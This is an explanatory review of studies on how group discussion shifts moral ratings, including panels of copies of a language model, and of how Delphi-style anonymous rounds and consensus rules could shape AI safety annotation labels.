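*Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) compared group and private ratings from 73 people in 16 groups of four or five. The full manuscript is a chapter of Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021). Participants read 16 stories in which someone broke a moral norm and brought about a greater benefit for others. Half were adapted from earlier research on sacrificial dilemmas. The researchers wrote the other half to be closer to ordinary life and to involve no killing. In some of these, the character did good by doing nothing, such as keeping quiet about a friend's unfaithful partner.

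Everyone first privately rated how acceptable each character's choice was in 16 stories, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each group then discussed eight of them for up to three minutes each and agreed on a rating for each one. Finally, everyone privately rated all 16 stories again. The eight undiscussed stories served as a control.

For the stories that groups discussed, private ratings averaged 3.99 before discussion, and the ratings that groups agreed on averaged 4.25. Afterwards, people's private ratings returned to about where they had started. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were about 16 times more likely if private ratings had not moved than if they had. Polarization can't easily explain the group ratings, because the starting average was almost exactly at the midpoint of 4, so there was no overall leaning to amplify.

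Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami found that groups gave more utilitarian verdicts than individuals, but that the effect did not last once people were alone again. Of the three explanations they considered, only one fits these results, which is that company eases the stress of approving a broken norm. If people had rejected sacrifices in front of others to look trustworthy, the groups would have been less utilitarian, and if shared reasoning had persuaded people, they should have stayed persuaded when they were alone. However, the researchers had registered these other two explanations in advance, but not the stress explanation.

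Keshmirian and colleagues tested whether discussion makes people more utilitarian by reducing their anxiety in a second experiment, held by video call with 70 people in 15 groups. Ratings of eight of the stories averaged 3.87 in private, 4.11 in groups and 4.01 in private again. Participants filled in an anxiety questionnaire after each stage. As predicted, they were less anxious after the group stage than after the first private one. But they were even less anxious after the final private stage, so those ratings should have been the most utilitarian, and they weren't. Keshmirian suggests that the calming effect of the group carried over, but accepts that this doesn't explain the private ratings. People may also relax as an experiment becomes familiar. This experiment couldn't rule that out because every group discussed every story, leaving no control.

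It is also less clear whether the shift disappeared in the second experiment. More than half of the rise remained in the final private average, which did not differ reliably from either the group average or the first private average. The evidence that people went back to their old views therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

### Consent in the group without private agreement

On a scale from 0 to 10, the rise in the first experiment would be about 0.4 points. That would move a panel whose private ratings average 6.2 over the threshold of 6.5, although its annotators would still rate the answer below it when asked alone.

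Someone who receives only the group label can't tell whether discussion persuaded the panel's members or changed only their joint verdict, because the label would be the same either way. A developer might then train a model to give advice that few of the annotators would defend on their own. If an auditor later asked the annotators individually and got lower ratings, she might conclude that they had become stricter or careless, though their views had not changed. People who use the model will also mostly read its answers alone, without a group to make a hard trade-off feel easier.

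Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami interpret the gap as normative influence, meaning that people agreed to a rating they did not privately accept. They also allow that people's values may really have shifted during the conversation. Either way, the group label is a poor record of what annotators think afterwards.

Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* describes two preregistered studies in which group judgments did change members' later private judgments. People judged ten dilemmas alone, in groups and then alone again, rating whether each of the two options was acceptable and whether it was morally required. The results went against a utilitarian shift. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required, so they seemed to settle on the least their members could agree on.

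This suggests another explanation for the results of Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, whose participants rated only how acceptable the utilitarian choice was. If groups find it easier to agree that any given action is permissible, their ratings would have risen even if nobody gave more weight to consequences. A safety panel that compromised in this way would approve more of a model's answers and more of its refusals. The wording of the question would then matter a great deal, because groups would say yes more often than individuals to "Is this answer acceptable?" and less often to "Is the model obliged to answer?"

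### Separating consequences, norms and reluctance to act

A standard sacrificial dilemma can't show why a group approves of more sacrifices, because anyone who chooses the better outcome also has to break a norm and act instead of doing nothing. The CNI model (consequences, norms, inaction), which Gawronski and Ng review, separates these factors by using four versions of each dilemma.

In one of their examples, the director of a hospital in a developing country has to decide what to do about a foreign student with a rare virus. In two versions, a medicine would stop the virus from spreading but would kill the student, so a norm forbids the director to give it. In the other two, the student will die unless the director lets her out of quarantine to go home for treatment, so a norm requires the director to act, but the virus may spread. Within each pair, the virus is either deadly to children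 and old people or causes only severe stomach cramps, which determines whether acting does more good than harm.

The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps:

1. With probability C, the person goes by consequences, acting if the benefits are larger than the costs and not otherwise.
2. If consequences don't settle it, then with probability N the person follows the norm, acting if it requires action and not acting if it forbids it.
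3. If neither settles it, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

In the version that matches a standard sacrificial dilemma, a norm forbids the act but its benefits are larger. A person can reach "act" at the first step or the third, so

P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

If C is 0.2 and N and I are both 0.5, this gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4. The table uses these invented values as its starting point and then changes one of them at a time:

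| Share who act | Forbidden, benefits larger | Forbidden, costs larger | Required, benefits larger | Required, costs larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| More weight on consequences (C = 0.3) | 47.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% | 52.5% |
| Less weight on norms (N = 0.31) | 47.5% | 27.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Less reluctance to act (I = 0.31) | 47.5% | 27.5% | 87.5% | 67.5% |

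Support for the forbidden act with larger benefits rises by the same amount in all three cases, so researchers who used only standard dilemmas could not tell the cases apart. With all four shares, they can estimate the best-fitting values of C, N and I.

Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, applied the model to groups. Groups were more sensitive to consequences (C) than individuals, but did not differ in sensitivity to norms (N) or reluctance to act (I). That counts against the stress explanation, since people who found it less stressful to approve a broken norm should have put less weight on norms. The finding about reluctance is the least secure, because I is a less reliable measure than C or N. Gawronski and Ng cite an earlier study that measured the same people twice, a month apart, and found correlations above 0.8 for C and N but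 only 0.41 for I.

*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments in which some people had to think of reasons before answering. Unlike the groups, which paid more attention to consequences, these people became more sensitive to norms, with no consistent change in their sensitivity to consequences. A project that requires a written reason for every label may therefore push its labels towards rules before any discussion starts. The project could easily miss this effect if it tested only standard sacrificial dilemmas, because thinking about reasons made no detectable difference on those in the first experiment.

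In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin object that the CNI model needs many people to give "perverse" answers when norms and consequences agree. In the table's starting row, for instance, 20% of people give the student a fatal medicine to spare others stomach cramps. Baron and Goodwin argue that such answers depend on how people interpret ambiguous items, so a difference in C or N may reflect interpretation rather than values. If one member of a group points out that the virus isn't deadly in this version, the whole group could then answer more in line with the consequences, which would raise C even though nobody's values have changed.

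### Groups that became less willing to sacrifice

In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, 119 Japanese women students answered the switch dilemma within five seconds, then with no time limit, and then after talking in groups of three or four. The number who gave the utilitarian answer, that they should pull the lever, fell from 63 to 52 to 44.

Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so anything else that changed between stages could have caused the fall. One possible cause is a questionnaire that the students filled in between their first two answers. Seven of its ten statements gave reasons against pulling the lever, such as not wanting to be responsible for a death, and only three gave reasons in favour. The later drop, a net change of eight students, could come from discussion, the extra time or a delayed effect of those statements. Repetition alone is a less likely cause,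 because private ratings of the undiscussed stories in the German experiment did not drift.

The questionnaire also casts doubt on the label "deontological". Students who were unwilling to take responsibility were consistently less likely to pull the lever, while agreement with statements about rights and dignity predicted their choices much less well. Unwillingness to take responsibility rose from 4.99 at the first answer to 5.31 at the end of the discussion. In the German experiments, sharing responsibility was supposed to make sacrifices easier to approve, but these students may have worried more about how others would see them.

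Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, asked 84 adolescents and 99 young adults in China what they would do in the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Participants answered alone, then had to agree on an answer in groups of three friends or acquaintances of the same age and sex. The adults were less willing to sacrifice one person to save others when deciding in groups than when alone, clearly so in the footbridge dilemma. The adolescents showed no detectable change.

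Some of this could happen without any persuasion. If every group simply took a vote, a view that most individuals held would win in an even larger share of the groups. The middle column below shows what such votes would produce if people had been grouped at random:

| Share choosing to act | Alone | If groups voted | In groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents, lever | 77% | 87% | 85% |
| Adolescents, footbridge | 55% | 57% | 61% |
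| Adults, lever | 45% | 43% | 35% |
| Adults, footbridge | 24% | 15% | 3% |

Voting would explain the adolescents' verdicts well but not the adults', since only one of the 33 adult groups agreed to push the man. Polarization could have added to the effect, as most of the adults already opposed pushing. Their stated reasons had little to do with a rule against killing. Adult groups that refused to push most often blamed the five people for being on the tracks, and next most often cited the legal trouble they might face for pushing. Only two of the reasons they gave were based on a moral principle.

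Jiang and colleagues suggest that their adults differed from the German adults because theirs had to decide what to do, while the Germans judged someone else's choice. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* describes research that supports this distinction, in which people who had to choose an action were more reluctant to act than people who judged whether the act was acceptable. Annotators usually judge a model's answer, so their task is closer to the German one. But the studies also differed in country, dilemmas and how well the group members knew each other, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

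Curseu, Fodor and colleagues (2020), in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, had 221 people decide on ten dilemmas, first alone and then in small groups. As in both German experiments, the groups were more utilitarian than their average member but less so than their most utilitarian one. Majority pressure had no significant effect on the groups' choices, but minorities did. Groups made more utilitarian choices when a minority dissented from the others' thinking, and fewer when a minority deviated from the group's norms. A panel's label may therefore depend on how its one or two dissenters behave, which a project can't predict from the average of the first private ratings.

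### Panels of language models

Some projects now get labels from panels of language models instead of people. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six models that newer systems have since overtaken, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model rated dilemmas alone, and then two or three copies of it discussed them for six rounds. In dilemmas about harming someone directly, the copies were more willing than the single model to accept harm for a greater benefit, and their odds of giving a higher rating were about 80% higher. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas where the harm was indirect.

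The researchers conclude that the mechanism differs from the one in human groups and varies between models. GPT-4.1, for example, became more willing to break a norm when that led to the best outcome, while groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some choices with the worst outcomes. These explanations are less certain than the shift itself, because the signs of the estimates don't always match the paper's description of them.

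It is also unclear how much of the shift depended on group discussion. The single models did not get six rounds to reconsider, and in the experiment with AI judges described earlier, most of the agreement came from judges reconsidering alone. A developer who checks one model's moral ratings and then has several copies produce the labels should at least check the panel's ratings too, since the copies may settle on a different standard from the one they all started with.

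### Would everyday safety labels shift?

Discussion doesn't seem to push moral verdicts in one direction. Groups that attend more to outcomes may still not add them up as a utilitarian would. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues cite an experiment on dividing limited resources in which discussion led people to favour whoever was worst off. A project therefore can't correct its group labels for the effect of discussion by subtracting a standard amount.

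Safety labels rarely involve killing one person to save five, but some involve a milder trade-off of the same kind. For example, a hundred people who are locked out and one burglar might all ask how to pick a lock, and an annotator who approves an answer accepts a little harm for a larger benefit. The closest evidence comes from the German stories about lying or keeping quiet, where the shift did not depend on killing. However, participants read in each of those stories that the greater benefit had come about. Annotators have to guess how many of the people asking are burglars, and a discussion that changes their guess could move the label either way.

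If panels give more weight to consequences, they should approve more answers whose benefits outweigh the risks and fewer whose risks outweigh the benefits, so their labels won't necessarily become more permissive overall. In the CNI table, the average across the four versions is 50% both before and after C rises, so the shift wouldn't show up in a project's overall approval rate.

A better check would be to write several versions of the same request, varying whether the guidelines forbid or require an answer and whether answering would do more good than harm. Annotators could rate them alone, in panels and alone again, while a control group rated them twice without discussion. If annotators also rated how acceptable it would be to refuse, the project could distinguish a panel that weighs consequences more heavily from one that has agreed to call everything acceptable.

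## How a Delphi procedure works on moral and safety labels

A Delphi procedure replaces live discussion with anonymous rounds of rating. It is meant to let annotators respond to one another's reasons without also being influenced, as they are in a live discussion, by who is speaking, how sure that person sounds and how much the group wants to finish.

### Origins at RAND

The RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the US Air Force, devised the Delphi procedure in the early 1950s. *More of an art than a science* (Drumm, Bradley and Moriarty, 2021) describes its first use. Seven experts imagined that they were Soviet planners, chose the best targets in the United States and estimated how many atomic bombs an attack would take. They also explained their answers and said what further information would make them more confident.

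*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an experiment whose original 1951 report remains secret. Dalkey and Helmer wanted "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts", and thought that round-table meetings led to hasty answers and discouraged independent thought. The name "Delphi" seems to have started as a joke at RAND about the Greek oracle, and neither of them liked it much.

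Early panels answered on paper. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, expected that experts would soon have consoles connected to a computer that would calculate the group's response and send it back to them. An ordinary labelling platform could now do this for thousands of items.

### What the four features remove and leave

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) defines Delphi by four features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and statistical aggregation. Each feature should relieve annotators of one social pressure but leaves another in place.

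| Feature | Pressure it should remove | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Deferring to senior colleagues or fearing their disapproval | Wanting to side with the majority |
| Repeated rounds | Defending a public position to save face | Wanting to match one's own earlier answer |
| Controlled feedback | Following whoever talks first or most | Following the displayed average, or the facilitator's slant |
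| Statistical aggregation | Giving way so that the group can report one answer | Giving way to end the rounds, if they continue until everyone agrees |

The displayed average matters most, because people conform to verdicts they can see even when they answer anonymously. Rowe and Wright warn that giving panelists statistics without reasons may encourage the group pressure that Delphi is meant to prevent.

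The facilitator also has more power than anyone in an ordinary discussion. Suppose one annotator writes, "He will think his car has broken down and may spend money he doesn't have on repairs." If the facilitator shortens this to "some concerns about honesty", the other annotators never learn about the money. She can avoid this by passing on the original comments with her summary. In a small team, though, colleagues may recognize who wrote a comment from its phrasing or a mention of legal training.

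### Steps for a labelling team

A team could run the procedure as follows:

1. Choose the panel. Rowe and Wright suggest 5 to 20 people with different kinds of knowledge, but say that no firm rule exists. If the label should represent a whole population, the project will need many such panels or a separate survey.
2. Write the question, the scale and the stopping rule before anyone rates. The classical procedure opens with a round in which panel members say what the important issues are, and the facilitator builds the questionnaire from their answers. Such a round could reveal that annotators mean different things by "harmful" before they attach numbers to it.
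3. Ask each annotator to rate the item privately and give a reason.
4. Send everyone the median, the quartiles and the reasons, without names. The median is the middle rating, and the quartiles mark off the middle half of the ratings.
5. Ask everyone to rate again privately, and tell them that they are free to keep their rating.
6. Repeat the feedback and the rating until the panel meets the stopping rule. Two or three rounds are usual.
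7. Report the final ratings together with those from earlier rounds, the reasons, the stopping rule and the number of people who left.

Delphi procedures differ in who has to give reasons. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the facilitator invites people whose answers fall outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider them. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone, since people can give the same answer for different reasons. Asking everyone also helps when annotators are paid by the task, because if only outliers have to write reasons, an annotator can save work by moving her answer towards the middle.

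The last step matters because people drop out between rounds. Suppose the annotator who gave a 3 in the first round quits, and the other four keep their ratings of 6, 6, 7 and 8. The mean rises from 6.0 to 6.75 and the variance falls from 2.8 to 0.69. The panel now seems to agree that the answer is acceptable, although nobody has changed their rating.

### Two rounds with five annotators

Take the AI model's reply to the woman whose father has dementia and keeps driving, which the annotators rated 3, 6, 6, 7 and 8. The median is 6 and the quartiles are 6 and 7, so under the classical rule the annotators at 3 and 8 must give reasons. (Some software would put the quartiles at 4.5 and 7.5, but 3 and 8 would still fall outside them.)

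The annotator at 3 writes that disabling the car in secret deceives the father about his own property. The one at 8 writes that the reply also tells the woman to speak to his doctor, and that pedestrians are in danger until he stops driving. Everyone reads both comments without knowing who wrote them, and rates again:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Private ratings | 3, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 4, 6, 6, 6, 7 |
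| Median | 6 | 6 |
| Quartiles | 6 and 7 | 6 and 6 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Variance | 2.8 | 0.96 |
| Label, with a threshold of 6.5 | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

The ratings have converged, and the panel has slightly depolarized, because its mean has moved 0.2 points towards the midpoint of 5. These numbers are invented to illustrate the procedure, so they are not evidence that Delphi protects a panel from polarization.

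The classical rule awkwardly requires annotators to explain smaller and smaller differences as a panel converges. Here, a rating of 7 was within the quartiles in the first round but falls outside them in the second, because the other ratings have moved closer together. An annotator who still thinks the answer deserves a 7 would now have to explain being one point above the median.

### Stopping at stability or at agreement

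A panel is stable when its ratings have stopped changing between rounds, and it agrees when enough of its ratings are close together. A panel that gives ratings of 2, 2, 6, 9 and 9 in two consecutive rounds is stable but divided. If the ratings instead move from 3, 6, 6, 7 and 8 to 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7, the panel now agrees closely, but its ratings might change again in another round.

Rowe and Wright recommend stopping once answers are stable from round to round. They say it would be a mistake to add rounds to force a consensus if people have fundamental reasons for differing. Annotators have such reasons on many moral items. One may care most about deception and another about pedestrians' safety, and each may already fully understand the other after one round.

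Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that in most cases in RAND's experiments, opinions started far apart and drew closer together in each later round. A team that keeps running rounds until its annotators agree may therefore eventually get agreement on any item. If the annotators know that the rounds continue until they agree, the last dissenters also know that they are delaying everyone else.

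Chance can also produce an apparent consensus. Suppose a panel's views never change, but its ratings vary a little from round to round, and each round has an independent 20% chance of meeting the team's definition of agreement. The chance of meeting it at least once in four rounds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so a team that stops at the first success would record a consensus for most such panels.

The team also needs to define stability. The average can stay the same while two annotators swap ratings, so the team should check each person's ratings as well as the average. It should also expect some ratings to change even without feedback, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, so requiring every rating to stay the same could keep a panel going indefinitely. The team could instead stop once ratings change no more than those of annotators who rate the items again without feedback.

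### How a late threshold can manufacture consensus

A team that ends the rounds once the panel agrees has to decide how much agreement is enough, and Delphi studies have no common standard. Drumm and colleagues cite a review of 100 Delphi studies in which the most common definition of consensus was a required percentage of the panel agreeing, though only 25 studies used it. The required percentage ranged from 50% to 97%, with a median of 75%.

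Drumm and colleagues say that researchers must define consensus before they begin. The five annotators show why. Each row below is a definition that a team could defend:

| Definition of consensus | First round: 3, 6, 6, 7, 8 | Second round: 4, 6, 6, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Quartiles no more than one point apart | Yes | Yes |
| At least 75% within one point of the median | No (60%) | Yes (80%) |
| At least 75% above the midpoint of 5 | Yes (80%) | Yes (80%) |
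| At least 75% below the threshold of 6.5 | No (60%) | Yes (80%) |
| At least 90% within one point of the median, and more than 60% exactly on it | No (60% and 40%) | No (80% and 60%) |

After the second round, 80% of the panel rates the answer above the midpoint and 80% rates it below the project's threshold. A team that picks its definition of consensus at this stage could report a consensus that the answer leans towards acceptable, a consensus that it falls short, or no consensus. This could happen without any dishonesty if the team tries a few common measures and keeps the one that gives the clearest result.

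The definition in the last row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which used it with a large panel and a five-point scale. The same definition sets a much stricter standard of agreement here, because one point is a smaller share of a scale from 0 to 10, and 90% of five annotators means all five.

Thresholds also determine what readers take away from a study. McClimans, Pressgrove and Campbell (2019), in *Objectives and outcomes of clinical ethics services*, asked specialists over three rounds what hospital ethics services should try to achieve. They called agreement of at least 70% "high" and of at least 51% "moderate". Seven objectives reached high agreement and three reached moderate agreement. All five outcomes reached only moderate agreement, so a report limited to high agreement would have listed none of them.

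Drumm and colleagues mention a proposal to match the consensus threshold to the stakes, with unanimity for matters of life and death and a simple majority for preferences. For safety labels, this is cautious only if the project also takes care with the items that don't reach the threshold. If it requires unanimity on dangerous requests and discards every item that falls short, the only dangerous requests left in its training data will be the ones that were easy to judge.

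### Delphi for questions of value

RAND's experts estimated quantities, but researchers can use the procedure on any question that people can rate. In 2006 Millar and colleagues published a manual for an "ethical Delphi", developed in a European project on the ethics of biotechnology. Experts form a "virtual committee" and exchange opinions and arguments remotely over several rounds. Muresan (2012), in *A Pluralist Ethical Decision-making Procedure*, describes the result as a map of where the experts agree and differ, which doesn't settle whether a technology is acceptable.

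Healthcare researchers have combined Delphi with vignettes, which are short descriptions of situations that might arise in practice. Wainwright and colleagues (2010), in *The use of vignettes within a Delphi exercise*, argue for this combination because general principles need interpretation and can conflict in a particular case. A safety team writing its guidelines would have the same problem. Its panel might quickly agree that a model should not help people deceive their relatives, but then disagree about the case of the father's car. If the Delphi rounds covered only the principle, the team would discover this disagreement after labelling had begun.

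Muresan proposes a more ambitious version, in which panel members apply different moral tests to the same policy. One might use a utilitarian method, another a Kantian or Christian one, and another might compare the policy with settled cases. A coordinator then runs Delphi rounds to bring their verdicts closer together.

Muresan gives two reasons for using several tests. People who apply different moral theories often reach the same verdict, and people who apply the same theory sometimes disagree. For example, several members of Romania's parliament who all actively supported Christian morality took opposing sides on legalizing prostitution. One expert per theory is therefore not enough to show what the theory implies.

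In the car example, a utilitarian might count the likely injuries, a Kantian might object to deceiving the father, and someone reasoning from cases might compare the plan with hiding a drunk friend's keys. These approaches could bring out considerations that five annotators working from instinct would miss. But a person asked to rate as a Kantian reports what she thinks Kant's theory implies, which may differ from her own view. A project should keep such ratings separate from ordinary private ratings.

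Muresan also gives the coordinator a lot of influence. The coordinator writes the panel's moral report, drawing on the statistical trend but also on their own moral wisdom and powers of persuasion. In a labelling project, this would bring back the single adjudicator that Delphi's equal weighting is meant to replace. The paper illustrates the proposal with existing committees but does not test it by running a panel.

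### Panels on AI risk and safety

Saeri and colleagues ran a large Delphi study on AI that included some moral questions. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds, and 214 completed all three. The experts estimated the severity of 24 AI risks and rated how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

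Between rounds, the researchers sent back histograms of the ratings and the experts' anonymous comments, both in full and in summary. They also pre-filled each expert's previous answers. This saved time but made keeping an old answer easier than changing it, so some of the stability between rounds may reflect convenience.

For most risks, the experts gave median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The medians for people affected by AI, who may not use it themselves, were mostly 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues consider the remaining disagreement about responsibility largely normative. For example, more data would not settle whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for what its customers' systems do, because that depends on where one thinks liability belongs. By contrast, they consider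 disagreement about who is vulnerable to the risks largely factual.

They also found more consensus at the extremes. When the median vulnerability rating was 5, 81% of the ratings they examined met their definition of consensus, compared with 14% when the median was 3. The definition explains part of this gap. If the median is 5 on a scale that ends at 5, at least half of the experts must have answered 5, which is already close to the required 60%. A median of 3 doesn't require that many experts to give the same answer. A labelling project that kept only items meeting this definition would therefore tend to lose items in the middle of the scale, even if annotators disagreed no more about them than about other items.

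Extra rounds can't fix a question that annotators interpret differently. The experts also rated risks to the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale listed only harms to people, institutions and the environment. Some experts thought the question about responsibility was about harm to AI systems, and others thought it was about harm to humans. The researchers left these ratings out of their main figures and warned readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the risk is unimportant. The facilitator has to rewrite such a question, because feedback on the ratings will only bring them closer together while they still mean different things.

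*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using Delphi to judge AI companies' safety policies. Graders would mark the policies from A to F on seven criteria, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then update their grades. They would not have to agree. The workshop makes this closer to estimate-talk-estimate, because graders would see who held which view. In that procedure, people rate privately, discuss their ratings and then rate privately again.

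No published data set appears to have moral or safety labels from a full Delphi procedure, though developers have used the procedure for other kinds of labels. In *WE model* (2022), for example, experts labelled a data set for predicting the film merchandise market, working in repeated rounds without communicating with one another.

Three safety projects use parts of the method:

- In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, three annotators per language labelled recordings, and then each privately reviewed the majority verdicts and flagged those they disagreed with. This resembles a Delphi round with feedback but no reasons. The person who flagged a recording then had to explain herself to the group, so anonymity ended exactly where there was a dispute.
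- For *ALTO* (2026), a collection of texts about online gender-based violence in Arabic, French and Swahili, researchers met annotators after each of the first two batches to discuss disagreements. They revised the guidelines, had annotators label the earlier texts again and kept the latest labels. Since the rules had changed between rounds, a changed label need not mean a changed opinion.
- In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts judged whether AI models' responses were safe, and the team reviewed disagreements only after recording everyone's independent labels. That preserves the first private ratings, but the project did not follow them with anonymous rounds.

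Turning any of these into a Delphi procedure would take little new software, but three rounds on every item could roughly triple the annotators' work. A project could limit this by sending only disputed items to further rounds. It would then also need to have a sample of those items re-rated without feedback, because disagreement on disputed items tends to fall the second time anyway.

### Whether consensus carries moral authority

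Delphi has had severe critics from early on, including at RAND. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. According to Drumm and colleagues, one of his many doubts was whether the consensus was authentic. They reply that careful preparation can reduce many of the problems he listed. RAND now publishes a manual and a checklist for judging the quality of Delphi studies.

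Better preparation would not answer the objection that agreement doesn't make a moral verdict right. A panel in 1850 could have followed every step above and agreed that a wife should obey her husband. Wainwright and colleagues, who favour the method, write that "we do not resolve moral questions by plebiscite", and Muresan accepts that a panel can reach consensus without being correct.

A panel can also agree on a factual question and still be wrong. Lalumera (2015), in *Overcoming Expert Disagreement In A Delphi Process*, discusses 12 experts who estimated how common dementia is around the world. For one African region, a measure of their agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.80 after they saw one another's estimates and comments. Lalumera stresses that such a result is not guaranteed to be knowledge. A later survey of the region could show that the panel was wrong, but no survey could show that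 about the five annotators' judgment of the father's car.

Lalumera also questions whether panel members believe what they agree to. She distinguishes belief from acceptance, which means choosing to treat a claim as true for some practical purpose. An expert may accept a figure because she thinks patients need an agreed one, even though she finds the evidence too weak. An annotator might likewise move from 3 to 5 because the project needs a usable standard. The new rating would not record the annotator's moral opinion, even though it was private and anonymous. A team could separate belief from acceptance by asking both "How acceptable do you think this answer is?" and "What rating could you accept as the project's standard?"

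One argument for consensus is that disagreement can be a sign of error. If four equally well-informed colleagues see no problem with an answer, an annotator who objects has some reason to suspect that she has made a mistake. Many philosophers hold that disagreement from such colleagues, whom they call epistemic peers, should lower her confidence. Others reply that people with different standards can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same evidence. That reply is hard to dismiss for moral items. An annotator who puts honesty first may disagree with her colleagues even though she has overlooked nothing, and without an answer key nobody can show that they are her peers in moral judgment.

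Agreement is more impressive when people reach it from different starting points. Muresan describes a US commission on research with human subjects whose members held conflicting moral theories but agreed quite easily on practical questions. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whose account Muresan follows, thought it more likely that the members had influenced one another in ways that were not wholly rational than that their verdicts were sound on any reasonable theory. A Delphi panel can help to distinguish these explanations because it records ratings before anyone has seen the others' answers. First-round agreement is better evidence of independent convergence than agreement that appears only after feedback.

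Consensus might also have authority as a fair way to settle a rule, even if it isn't evidence of moral truth. Muresan argues that a new moral rule needs public debate and acceptance by the society that will live under it, so his panel only advises the people who make the final decision. This reasoning gives little support to the authority of a small panel of annotators, because the model's users did not choose them and most will never know the panel existed.

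A more modest defence of Delphi is that it can show what people disagree about without settling it. Saeri and colleagues say their own results expose some disagreements rather than resolving them. For a moral label, the useful information is how ratings change between rounds. If the annotator who gave a 3 moves to 6 after reading that the reply mentions the doctor, the disagreement came from a sentence she had missed. If she has read every comment and stays at 3 because the plan deceives the father, the disagreement is about values.

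Seeking consensus can erase this information. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that answers may drift towards averages and general statements that hide experts' conditions and differing interpretations. For example, two annotators may both rate the reply 6, one thinking it acceptable only if a doctor has already told the father to stop driving, and the other only if the woman tells him afterwards. They count as agreeing perfectly, but they would rate a reply differently if it met only one of these conditions.

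## Structured rounds compared with free discussion

Researchers have compared the Delphi procedure with ordinary conversation since the 1960s. They have nearly always used questions with a correct answer, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, so that they can measure which procedure gets closer. A labelling project has to work out how far their findings apply to moral questions, such as whether a daughter may secretly disable her father's car.

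### Face-to-face discussion at RAND

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports RAND experiments in which 14 groups of students answered about 350 general-knowledge questions. Dalkey concluded that, more often than not, anonymous rounds made a group's answer more accurate and face-to-face discussion made it less accurate. He had much more evidence about the rounds than about the discussion.

In the rounds, students answered alone, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. The new median was more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80. In two experiments, students also answered a second time without seeing anyone else's answers. Their medians improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16, so just answering a second time probably does not explain the gains.

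Only two of the RAND experiments tested discussion, with 20 questions each. In one, ten graduate students formed two groups of five. Each group answered half the questions in discussion and half in four anonymous rounds. The anonymous median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 26% of the time. The discussion was also highly structured. A randomly chosen leader had the group list what it knew, devise several ways of working out the answer and judge which was soundest.

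In the other experiment, 23 people answered alone, answered again after seeing the median and quartiles, and then talked in small groups before answering a third time. The feedback improved the median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. The discussion improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8. Because the feedback came first, there were fewer errors left for the discussion to correct, and discussion alone might have done better.

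Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices, and the forecasts of students who worked however they liked were more accurate on 2. Afterwards the teams met to discuss a few of the indices. Discussion worsened the Delphi teams' forecasts in seven cases out of nine but improved the other teams' forecasts in six out of nine. This difference may be because the Delphi forecasts were more accurate to begin with. The results support Dalkey's more cautious conclusion, that discussion had shown no advantage over averaging, better than they support the claim that discussion does harm.

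### Counting wins and losses

Rowe and Wright later reviewed the experiments on Delphi and counted five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups and one in which they were less accurate. Their summary reports one tie, but the body of the review lists two, along with a study in which Delphi groups did better on general knowledge but worse on forecasts. Delphi groups were more accurate than averages of independent judgments in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two.

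Five wins to one is weak evidence, because six tosses of a fair coin come out at least that lopsided 22% of the time. The twelve wins over averaging are also weaker evidence than they seem. Only five of those studies reported significant gains, and two of the five may have analysed the same data. In five others, Delphi did better more often than not, or by too little to rule out chance. In the remaining two, it helped only under some conditions, such as when panel members knew the subject. In one of the two losses to averaging, panels were less accurate after the rounds than before on seven of eight items.

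A tally also counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one. Rowe and Wright acknowledge that the differences are not always large and that a Delphi panel may not be worth the extra time and money.

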